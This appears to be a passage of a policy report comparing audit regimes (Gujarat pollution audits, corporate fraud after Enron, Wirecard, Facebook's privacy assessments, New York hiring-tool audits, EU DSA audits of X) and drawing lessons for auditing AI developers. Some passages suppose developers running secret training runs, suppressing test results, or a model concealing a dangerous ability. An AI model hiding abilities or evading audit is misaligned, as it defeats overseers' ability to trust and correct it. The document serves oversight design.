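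The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every treated plant received all four. Two findings offer some indication, but the researchers did not randomise either factor, so this evidence is weaker than the main results. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at untreated plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

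Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts of the reform would work well alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work, or pass some of it back to the client. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. And if auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old prices, their fees would not have covered the cost of sampling.

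### Why the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured pollution at treated and untreated plants, including those that had filed no audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants. Plants knew the dates of audit visits in advance and could run their filters just for those days, but that would not have lowered readings taken months later.

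Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. Readings showed no visible change up to about the 75th percentile, but fell by more than half a standard deviation at the 95th. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. The researchers kept the extreme readings because the plants that produced them also had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

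The regulator's enforcement habits explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, it responded with a closure warning or a disconnection order in under 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in over 70% of cases. These were real threats, since about a tenth of the plants had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the study. An honest report was therefore a much greater risk to an extreme polluter than to a plant slightly over the limit. So the experiment shows what honest audits achieve when whoever receives them already punishes the worst offenders.

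Between 26% and 36% of plants, depending on the group, filed no audit in a given year despite the threat of closure. Some had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, but others seem to have taken the risk. The data suggest that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that did not file. The new rules did not clearly change this, and better incentives for auditors cannot expose plants that are never audited.

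Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to see whether the reform weakens over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### More inspections without better targeting

Instead of reforming private audits, a regulator can send more government inspectors. The same team tested this in an overlapping experiment with the same regulator. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, the experiment covered 960 plants, 481 of which received extra inspections. Each of these 481 plants was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average. They received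 more than twice as many inspections as the other plants.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that extra inspections barely improved compliance. The researchers think this is because the extra inspections went to plants at random, and so found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator targeted itself. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model of these choices, the researchers estimated that a targeted inspection reduces pollution three times as much as a random one.

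This is consistent with the first experiment, which randomly assigned auditors to plants. The second randomly chose which plants got the extra visits. Assigning auditors at random stops a plant from picking a friendly one, but choosing plants at random sends inspectors to many that are clean or too slightly over the limit to be punished. Random checks work well in the inspection game partly because all potential offenders in it are assumed to be alike, whereas Gujarat's plants differed widely.

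An inspector with complete discretion could use it to spare a friend. The regulator also had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of that information by showing the regulator where to send its inspectors. An auditor inside an AI company must similarly choose which logs to read. It could make some checks at random, so that any department might be checked, and use the rest to follow up discrepancies it has already found.

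### From the experiment to national rules

Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago whose researchers took part in the experiment. Four years later, India's central government described Gujarat's experience as "a compelling case for other states". EPIC's account shows that the reform was politically feasible, but it doesn't show that the effects lasted because it includes no measurements of audit accuracy after adoption.

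In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules that copy part of the design. The rules require random assignment of auditors, and they let auditors enter sites, take samples and obtain documents when a government body has assigned the audit. But another clause lets auditors accept work assigned by the company, and the rules don't specify how this fits with random assignment. They leave fees to later guidelines and include neither back-checks nor pay linked to accuracy. Auditors who falsify data can lose their registration, but Gujarat's auditors already faced that threat when they were inventing readings.

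It is too early to judge the results of India's Environment Audit Rules, 2025. According to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, the ministry chose the council in March 2026 to certify auditors, and application forms will be available soon. India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* (2026), published on 1 December, is a guide for businesses still preparing to comply. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique in Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

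### What an AI audit could copy

Random assignment and central payment do not depend on what the auditor measures, so AI audits could adopt both. A public body could draw the auditor from a list of qualified firms and pay it from a levy on developers, similar to the separate fund Kalkar and colleagues propose. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they must first learn a client's books, and the same would probably apply when they must learn a developer's computer systems.

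A draw also needs enough firms. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms. If only three firms could audit a leading AI developer, the developer might offer consulting work to all three and keep influence over whichever one the draw selected. Barring auditors from other paid work for the companies on the list would prevent this.

A flat fee is harder to apply to AI audits. In Gujarat, the regulator's price list for sampling gave a good idea of what a proper audit cost, and the sampling was finished once a set of readings had been taken. An auditor looking for secret training runs or suppressed test results could always look further. With a fixed fee, it earns more per hour by stopping early, unless someone checks how thoroughly it worked.

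Back-checks work best on a quantity that a second party can measure independently before it changes. Some claims about AI systems qualify, such as a model's score on a fixed set of tests or the number of incidents in a log. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning if the developer had kept the exact version of the model that the auditor examined. The team would have to recheck individual tests and records, because there are too few audits to sample whole ones. An audit team in Gujarat that visited a full load of 15 plants three times a year and measured eight pollutants on each visit would produce 360 readings, and checking 20% of them would give 72 chances to catch it lying. If whole audits were repeated at the same rate, a firm that audited one AI developer a year would face a back-check about twice a decade.

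Many of the most important questions about AI safety have no measurable quantity like a plant's emissions. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a model is concealing a dangerous ability, and a third opinion would not settle the matter the way a second chimney reading settles a dispute about emissions. Gujarat's auditors also did not have to find out what anyone knew, because a reading above the limit was a violation whatever the plant manager believed.

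Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky in such cases. If the only benchmark is a second auditor's opinion, each auditor earns most by predicting what the other will say, and if most audits find nothing, the safest prediction is that nothing is wrong. A back-check could still establish whether the auditor read the logs and held the interviews listed in its report. That would catch an auditor who reported work it hadn't done, but not one who did the work and drew the wrong conclusion.

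Duflo and colleagues mention another way to test a monitor, from a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012). The monitor's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. They did not need this in Gujarat because pollution varied on its own and the colleges could measure it again. When an AI auditor's findings can't be checked with a second measurement, the auditor's employer could plant a known fault and see whether the auditor reports it.

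## Company accounts: how much fraud auditors miss despite legal access

Auditors of company accounts have long had powers that auditors of AI developers are only starting to ask for. Listed companies must be audited every year, and their auditors have a right to the evidence. These audits have gone on long enough for economists to estimate how much fraud nobody detects. They put it at about two frauds in three for large American companies around 2000.

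### What an audit promises

An auditor's exact powers vary by country. German law lets an auditor inspect a company's books, cash and stock, and demand from its managers any explanation or proof that a careful audit needs. An auditor who finds serious breaches of the law must report them to the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. In the United States, an auditor who finds a likely illegal act must tell the company's managers and directors. If they ignore a serious case, it must be reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator.

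Auditors following international standards promise only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. This means a high but not absolute level of assurance, and a misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors test samples and may accept a document as genuine unless something about it looks wrong, so a good forgery can go undetected.

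A search for fraud starts from suspicion. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), on the German payments company Wirecard, explains that such a search sometimes requires stronger evidence than an annual audit does. For example, investigators may trace chains of transactions back to their origin. This takes much longer per transaction, so no auditor could do it for a whole company every year.

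### Who exposes the frauds that come to light

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to identify who exposed each one. In about 30% of cases the company revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Auditors exposed 10.5% of the other 152, compared with 17% for employees, 14.5% for short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), 13% each for journalists and industry regulators, and 7% for the SEC. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements lowers the auditors' share to 7% and raises the journalists' to 24%.

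Poor access does not explain the auditors' low share, because auditors and employees were the only two groups who got most of their information from inside the company. But employees come across fraud in their ordinary work, while an auditor sees a sample of the records for part of the year.

Auditors also had a reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came to light some other way. Only about 16 auditors exposed a fraud, so the first figure is rough, but chance does not easily explain such a large gap. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that these auditors won enough new clients to make up for the loss.

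These shares measure only who found a fraud first, and they leave out most of what an audit might achieve. There is no scandal to count if an auditor makes a client correct its accounts before publication, or if a finance director decides against a fraud because auditors will check the accounts. The 10.5% therefore understates the value of auditing by an unknown amount.

External auditors do even worse in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15% and external auditors no more than 3%, although 83% of the victims had external audits of their accounts.

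The survey is a poor test of external auditors because most of the cases were thefts by staff. The median loss was $104,000, too small to be material in a large company's accounts, and only 6% of cases involved falsified accounts. The survey does offer weak evidence that unannounced checks help. Organisations that used surprise audits had half the median loss of those that did not, and their frauds lasted 8 months instead of 16, but these organisations may simply have been better run.

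### Estimating the frauds that nobody finds

A count of exposed frauds leaves out those that stayed hidden. The same three economists later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, to estimate the number of hidden frauds.

Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen also audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, which suddenly had to find new auditors. The new auditors had a strong incentive to look hard for fraud, since they did not want to take on a client like Enron. Journalists, investors and short sellers were also suspicious of any company Andersen had audited.

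The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds began before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, so deterrence could not affect the result.

The method needs two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients were no more likely than other companies to be committing fraud. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Suppose 10% of the companies in each group were committing fraud. The scrutiny would expose all of it at former Andersen clients, or 10 companies in every 100. If only 3 in every 100 of the other companies were caught, the normal detection rate would be 3/10, or 30%. In general,

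detection rate = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

The true level of fraud cancels out, so nobody has to know it. The economists applied the formula to four kinds of case.

| Kind of case | Number exposed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, other than clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud at large | 63 | 0.47 |
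| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 0.52 |

The first row is the most informative about auditors. Auditors exposed fraud at former Andersen clients at more than three times the rate at other companies. The new auditors had the same legal powers as other companies' auditors, so the difference came from how hard they looked and how much they feared missing something. With only 21 cases, the exact ratio is uncertain, but it suggests that auditors with guaranteed access still miss a lot of fraud if they have little reason to search.

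The economists' best estimate combines the first two rows and gives a detection rate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). Each year about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives a true rate of about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. These are alleged frauds that ended in settlements, so nobody proved intent in court. The 10% figure also depends on a detection rate taken from other kinds of case, and using the 0.47 measured for securities fraud itself would reduce it to about 7%.

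If between a third and a half of securities frauds came to light, and auditors were the first to expose about a tenth of those, they were first in roughly 5% of all cases at most. Many securities frauds, such as hiding a price-fixing deal from shareholders, are not the kind that an audit of the accounts is designed to find.

### Did the extra scrutiny find everything?

The scrutiny that followed Andersen's collapse almost certainly did not expose all the fraud at its former clients. About a quarter of them kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm. New auditors would not normally find price fixing however hard they looked, and the SEC lacks the budget to pursue every case. This is why the economists trust the first two rows of the table more than the last two.

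If the scrutiny of former Andersen clients didn't expose all of their fraud, the true detection rate is lower than the estimate of 0.33. For example, if it exposed only 80%, the rate would be about 0.26. Scrutiny of other companies also rose after Enron, so the estimate overstates how much fraud is normally detected.

The estimate of missed fraud could also be too high, if Andersen's clients really were worse than other companies. Their rate of exposed fraud before 2001 was no higher, but this is weak evidence because a lax auditor would have exposed less. Andersen's clients also did no worse on statistical scores based on signs of manipulation in published accounts, which is better evidence because the scores don't depend on anyone being caught. In 2004–2006, when the special attention to Andersen's former clients had faded, the two groups were caught at similar rates.

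A harder problem is that a nervous new auditor may have restated accounts that were debatable rather than fraudulent, since it could blame its predecessor. If a fifth of the cases at former Andersen clients were like this, the detection rate would be about 0.41, and most frauds would still have gone undetected.

### Wirecard

Fraud at Wirecard survived years of audits. The company processed card payments and belonged to the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. The audit firm EY approved its accounts for 2016, 2017 and 2018.

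In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that most of Wirecard's profit came from three little-known partner companies, which were supposed to process payments for it. The reporters had internal spreadsheets and help from whistleblowers, one of whom said revenue in a Dubai subsidiary's books did not seem to match any cash flow. They also contacted 34 supposed customers and found reasons to doubt that the business was real. Dyck and colleagues would probably have credited the discovery to employees, because they count journalists as the source only when an article relies on no one else.

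The audit firm Byrne Curtin Kelly, not EY, approved the 2016 and 2017 accounts of the group's Irish subsidiary, one of the subsidiaries that booked the partners' revenue. The audit partner who signed them later admitted breaking the rules, according to IAASA (2023), Ireland's audit regulator.

In October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, a rival of EY, to investigate the allegations. KPMG could choose its own methods but depended on Wirecard and its partners for evidence. Some documents arrived months late and others never came. Managers repeatedly postponed interviews. Nearly all the documents KPMG received were electronic copies, which it could not authenticate.

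The partners had supposedly paid about €1 billion into accounts held by a trustee. KPMG received no bank statements for these accounts, only letters from the trustee confirming the balances, and the trustee had stopped answering Wirecard's inquiries. KPMG could trace just €85 million in payments, about 8% of the total, which had gone to accounts at Wirecard's own bank.

Wirecard also said that there were no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017. EY then gave KPMG minutes of those meetings four days before the report was due.

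Wirecard supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. They broadly matched the accounts, and early checks raised no serious doubt that they were genuine. But agreement between two sets of records from the same company is weak evidence, because a company that invents revenue can also invent matching transactions. An auditor of an AI developer would face the same problem if the developer supplied both the computing logs and the summary they were meant to confirm.

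KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not say whether Wirecard's revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed, and called this "an obstacle to the investigation". Wirecard (2020) announced that the inquiry had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal* reports that EY had seen the draft and warned the company that KPMG could not account for about half of its revenue and all of its operating profit. Investors gave more weight to the report than to the announcement, and the shares fell by 26%.

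A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) argued that the revenues had been verified by the standard of an annual audit. It relied on contracts, invoices and balance confirmations, largely the same evidence that KPMG had found insufficient. In June, Wirecard admitted that about $2 billion of its assets probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later.

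The limits of reasonable assurance do not excuse EY's audits of Wirecard, because Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found that EY breached its professional duties in all three years' audits. It took action against the firm and five of its auditors. The penalty was a €500,000 fine and a two-year ban on taking new public-interest clients, according to Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*.

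Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial since December 2022. He denies the charges and maintains that the partner business was real. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no indication that it was, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports. The verdict is due on 14 January 2027, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Wirecard* (2026).

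### When a missing document is a finding

In its report, KPMG listed the evidence that a company with real revenue should have been able to produce and said that Wirecard had not produced it. This was damaging even though KPMG never proved that the revenue was false.

A missing document is stronger evidence of fraud when honest companies rarely fail to produce it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has invented its revenue, and that 90% of such companies would fail to supply bank statements. If the company fails to supply them, the chance of fraud rises to 82% if only 5% of honest companies would also fail (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04)), but only to 31% if half of them would.

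Guaranteed access therefore helps even when a company defies it. While access is voluntary, an AI developer may have many innocent reasons for refusing to show its computing bills, so a refusal is only weak evidence of misconduct. Once every developer has to keep those bills and hand them over, few honest ones will fail to do so. This would give much stronger support to the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

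The auditor must still be able to report the gap, for example through the "insufficient evidence" result that Kalkar and colleagues propose. But a company can present an inconclusive report as if it cleared the company, as Wirecard tried to do, so the full text needs to reach people who will read it.

A right of access to the company may also fail to cover evidence that others hold. Wirecard's partners and trustee held the crucial records, and KPMG could not compel them to cooperate. Many AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so an auditor looking for a secret training run would want records directly from the cloud company, which has less reason than the developer to falsify them.

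### What changed after Enron

The United States responded to Enron with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The law moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors and created a supervisory body for audit firms. The audited company still pays its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. A new auditing standard in October 2002 also gave auditors more responsibility for looking for fraud.

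Dyck and colleagues found that the auditors' share of exposed frauds then rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's from 5% to 10%. The increase for auditors is encouraging but hard to interpret, because there were few auditor cases in total and the later period includes the months when new auditors were closely examining the accounts of former Andersen clients. A larger share of exposed frauds also does not show that fraud became rarer.

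A small fall in fraud could be enough to justify the law's cost. The economists who studied Andersen estimated that compliance cost about $20 billion a year and that fraud cost shareholders $254 billion in 2004. On those figures, the law would pay for itself if it cut the share of large companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%, but the economists could not establish whether it did.

The Act also protected employees who report fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found no effect from this protection. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to have worked better. Under an older law, people who expose fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of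 the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Even so, ACFE found rewards at only 14% of the organisations in its 2026 survey.

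## Audits required of technology companies: Facebook, New York hiring tools and European platforms

Governments have also begun to require audits of how technology companies treat their users. The auditors have few of the shared standards that auditors of company accounts developed over decades. The company usually hires the auditor and often influences what the auditor measures. Other people have since investigated the same conduct at Facebook, in New York and in the European Union, so their findings can be compared with the auditors' reports.

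### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, settled a privacy case against Facebook with a binding order. *FOIA Cases*, from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, quotes the order's central terms. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much access it gave outside companies to users' data, or what it did to check how those companies protected the data. It also required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years.

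Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its auditor. The FTC was responsible for approving and monitoring the process, according to the Daily Herald, but William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, said the country had been trying to do this "on the cheap".

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. The data was harvested between 2014 and 2016, according to EPIC. PwC's third assessment covered 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, according to ARN's *PwC had cleared Facebook privacy practices during leak period*. That period began after the harvesting did, but it included most of 2015, the year Facebook found out about it, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating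 with sufficient effectiveness" throughout the period.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal became public in March 2018, when newspapers published a former employee's account. After a year-long investigation, the FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty in July 2019, alleging that Facebook had repeatedly deceived users about their privacy settings, in violation of the 2012 order. It also alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules.

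PwC's opinion covered less than it seemed to. PwC based it on "the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", meaning that Facebook's managers described the company's safeguards and PwC judged whether they worked. Suppose the description included a rule that every app developer must accept Facebook's data policy. An assessor could confirm that every developer had clicked "accept" without learning what any of them did with the data. Cambridge Analytica got its data from the developer of a quiz app, who passed it on outside Facebook's systems. Facebook's controls could have worked as described while this happened.

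Once Facebook knew about the transfer, though, PwC could have learned of it from Facebook's staff and files. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* says it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC, or whether PwC had found out and not told the FTC. If Facebook kept quiet, PwC failed to discover the transfer, and an assessor who asked more questions might have found it. If PwC knew, it failed to report the transfer, and more access would have made no difference.

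Outsiders could not easily judge the assessment either. After the scandal broke, EPIC (2018) filed a freedom-of-information request and obtained a redacted copy.

The 2019 order now requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and not to rely primarily on what managers assert. Facebook may not misrepresent anything to the assessor. Facebook still hires the assessor, but the FTC must approve the choice and can remove the assessor later. The assessor reports every quarter to a privacy committee of Facebook's board.

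In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. The assessor's stricter duties may explain the contrast with PwC's clean opinion, but any assessor appointed after a $5 billion penalty also had good reason to look hard, as Arthur Andersen's successors did after Enron.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers that use such tools have needed an independent audit for race and gender bias every year. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The employer, or the company that sells the software, hires the auditor and supplies the data. For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates

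impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 often counts as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

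These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their own software is covered. According to SHRM's *New York City AI Law*, lawmakers narrowed the scope late in the drafting. The law applies only if the tool largely replaces human judgement, so an employer can claim that its tool is not covered because its recruiters make the decisions. If 20% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 78 should have posted an audit and fewer than a quarter of them did. If only 5% used one, nearly all of them complied. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was not covered by it, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

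Nearly all the audits that employers posted showed impact ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues think employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them may explain this too. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has a strong motive to decide that it doesn't, since a rejected applicant could use the published figure in court. Even if every published audit is accurate, together they could still give far too favourable a picture of the tools in use.

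The fines for breaking the law are also low, at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers among the reasons.

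The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city's own agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Nobody has established that all 17 were breaches. The Comptroller's staff rechecked the same companies the agency had examined, so differences between companies cannot explain the gap.

The city had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. These are the employers a regulator most needs to find, but complaints won't lead it to them, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't know to complain about it.

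### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors a stronger legal position than either American scheme did at first. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the European Union must commission and pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, they must give the auditor access to data and premises, and confidentiality must not hinder the audit. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the other safeguards. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform may not interfere with the auditor's choice of samples.

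The auditor's overall opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* sets out, and the auditor must explain anything it could not audit. The auditor also reaches a conclusion on each duty, and failure on any one makes the overall opinion negative.

Platforms still choose their auditors. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Many auditors already had business relationships with the platforms (Tech Policy Press, *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*).

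The rules also leave auditors to devise most of their own tests, and they often started from benchmarks the platforms had set. Zornetta quotes a critic who compared this to students supplying the "answer key" for their own homework. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a duty to let users label paid promotion. All eight passed, although their auditors had interpreted the duty differently.

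Despite this, the auditors found many faults. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that every audit in the first year except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the second year, 19 of the 21 platforms that had published their reports received a negative opinion. Zornetta found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in nearly all the platforms' public reports. X, formerly Twitter, had left five months of data out of its published user numbers because of a technical fault.

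Many of the failures concerned concrete duties that an auditor can check against a file. According to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, platforms in the second year most often failed the duty to tell people promptly what they had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. Auditors failed 43% of platforms on it. (KPMG audits some of these platforms itself.) This pattern fits Brundage and colleagues' argument that mistakes and sloppy practice are easier to catch than deception.

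### Two verdicts on X

The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, which Pingen (2026) describes in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* as the first non-compliance decision under the Act. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, had already reported conclusions on the same duties in *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), which X published and which covers the year to 23 August 2024.

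| Duty | FTI, August 2024 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to deceive users through design | Negative | Breach |
| To provide a searchable and reliable archive of advertisements | Positive with comments | Breach |
| To include the required information in the archive | Positive | Information missing (part of the same breach) |
| To give researchers access to public data | Positive | Breach |
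| To analyse and reduce risks to society | Mostly negative | Still investigating |

FTI and the Commission both found that X did not comply with the rules on deceptive design, but for different reasons. The Commission objected to the blue checkmark, which had once shown that Twitter had verified an account and which X now sold to subscribers. FTI's objection was that X had no reliable procedure for spotting manipulative features. When FTI tested the interface itself, it saw nothing obviously deceptive. X could have followed FTI's recommendations by writing a better procedure and still sold the checkmark.

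FTI passed X on researchers' access. But the Commission found that X put unnecessary obstacles in researchers' way and stopped them from collecting public data independently, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

The disagreement over the advertising archive is the most informative, because both sides explained what they did. The law requires an archive that people can search by several criteria and that other software can query through an application programming interface (API). FTI found that X's search tool was too difficult for an average user and could search only one country at a time. When FTI tried the API, it got an error message. FTI nevertheless concluded that X complied overall.

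X then cited this favourable conclusion in its defence. In its *Commission Decision* (2025), the European Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit's outcome at face value, and that FTI's failed API test alone pointed to a breach. In the Commission's view, FTI had found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The Commission could use that evidence only because FTI had to publish its reasoning as well as its verdict. PwC's short opinion on Facebook shows that published audits do not always include that reasoning.

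FTI also missed a more basic fault. It checked the archive's contents by confirming that each search result it looked at contained the required information. This could not reveal advertisements that X had left out of the archive, because they would not appear in the results.

A researcher at ISC-PIF, a French research institute, took 31,362 advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024 and looked for samples of them in the archive. The archive contained only 58% of a random sample of 250 and 52% of a larger sample from major advertisers.

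FTI could have done the same with five randomly chosen advertisements that users had seen. If 58% of advertisements are in the archive, the chance that all five would be there is 0.58⁵, or about 7%, so the check would have had about a 93% chance of finding at least one missing. The researcher had no right to enter X's offices or question its staff, but he could find the gaps because he had a list of advertisements that X did not control.

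The Commission's staff tested the archive and found that X made users wait 200 seconds for a report. When the staff bypassed the wait, they got accurate reports in 15 seconds. FTI's published findings on the archive do not mention the delay.

### How far the comparison is fair

FTI had about five months to audit dozens of duties. The Commission spent two years investigating a handful of them and could demand information from X. The Commission could also decide what the law meant, subject to the courts, whereas FTI had to interpret words such as "searchable" without official guidance. X may have misread them too, and a breach caused by a misunderstanding is not misconduct. The 200-second wait is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, since the Commission found that it was intentional.

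The French study's advertisements all date from the year FTI audited. The Commission had published its preliminary view on all three breaches on 12 July 2024, more than six weeks before FTI finished. FTI therefore passed X on two duties that the Commission had already publicly accused the company of breaching.

FTI concluded that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithms, moderation and advertising could contribute to harms to society, such as the spread of illegal content, or done enough to reduce them. No other auditor in the first year gave a negative conclusion on these duties, according to Albert. The Commission opened its own investigation in December 2023 and had still not reached a decision two years later. An auditor can move faster than a regulator partly because its conclusion carries no fine and does not have to hold up in court.

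### What FTI did when evidence was missing

X withheld evidence from its auditor, FTI, despite a legal duty to give access. FTI reported that X treated some information as commercially or legally privileged, gave it redacted documents and did not make some experts available. As a result, FTI cut back its planned tests of X's compliance with several duties.

FTI then drew different conclusions from similar gaps in evidence. The DSA bans advertisers from targeting people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or health, and X used a list of forbidden terms to prevent this. X let FTI see only a small sample of the list. FTI could not complete its tests, but it still gave X a positive conclusion with "a high level of assurance". It gave a negative conclusion when X failed to supply its analysis of which factors matter most in ranking posts, and no conclusion when it could not confirm that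 X had kept the documents behind its risk assessments.

Some of these gaps may have mattered more than others. But a company has less reason to hand over an embarrassing document if it cannot predict whether withholding it will lead to a pass or a failure. A fixed rule that missing evidence can never support a positive conclusion would remove the temptation to withhold it. This rule would be milder than the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend, because the auditor would not have to assume that the company was hiding something.

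X's duty to give its auditor access does not guarantee that access either. FTI could record that X had withheld something, but had no quick way to make X hand it over. The neutral arbitrator that Kalkar and colleagues propose would provide one.

### X changes its auditor

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risks to society. Albert reports that X cited legal uncertainty and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the next audit, X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating, so it did not follow up on FTI's negative findings.

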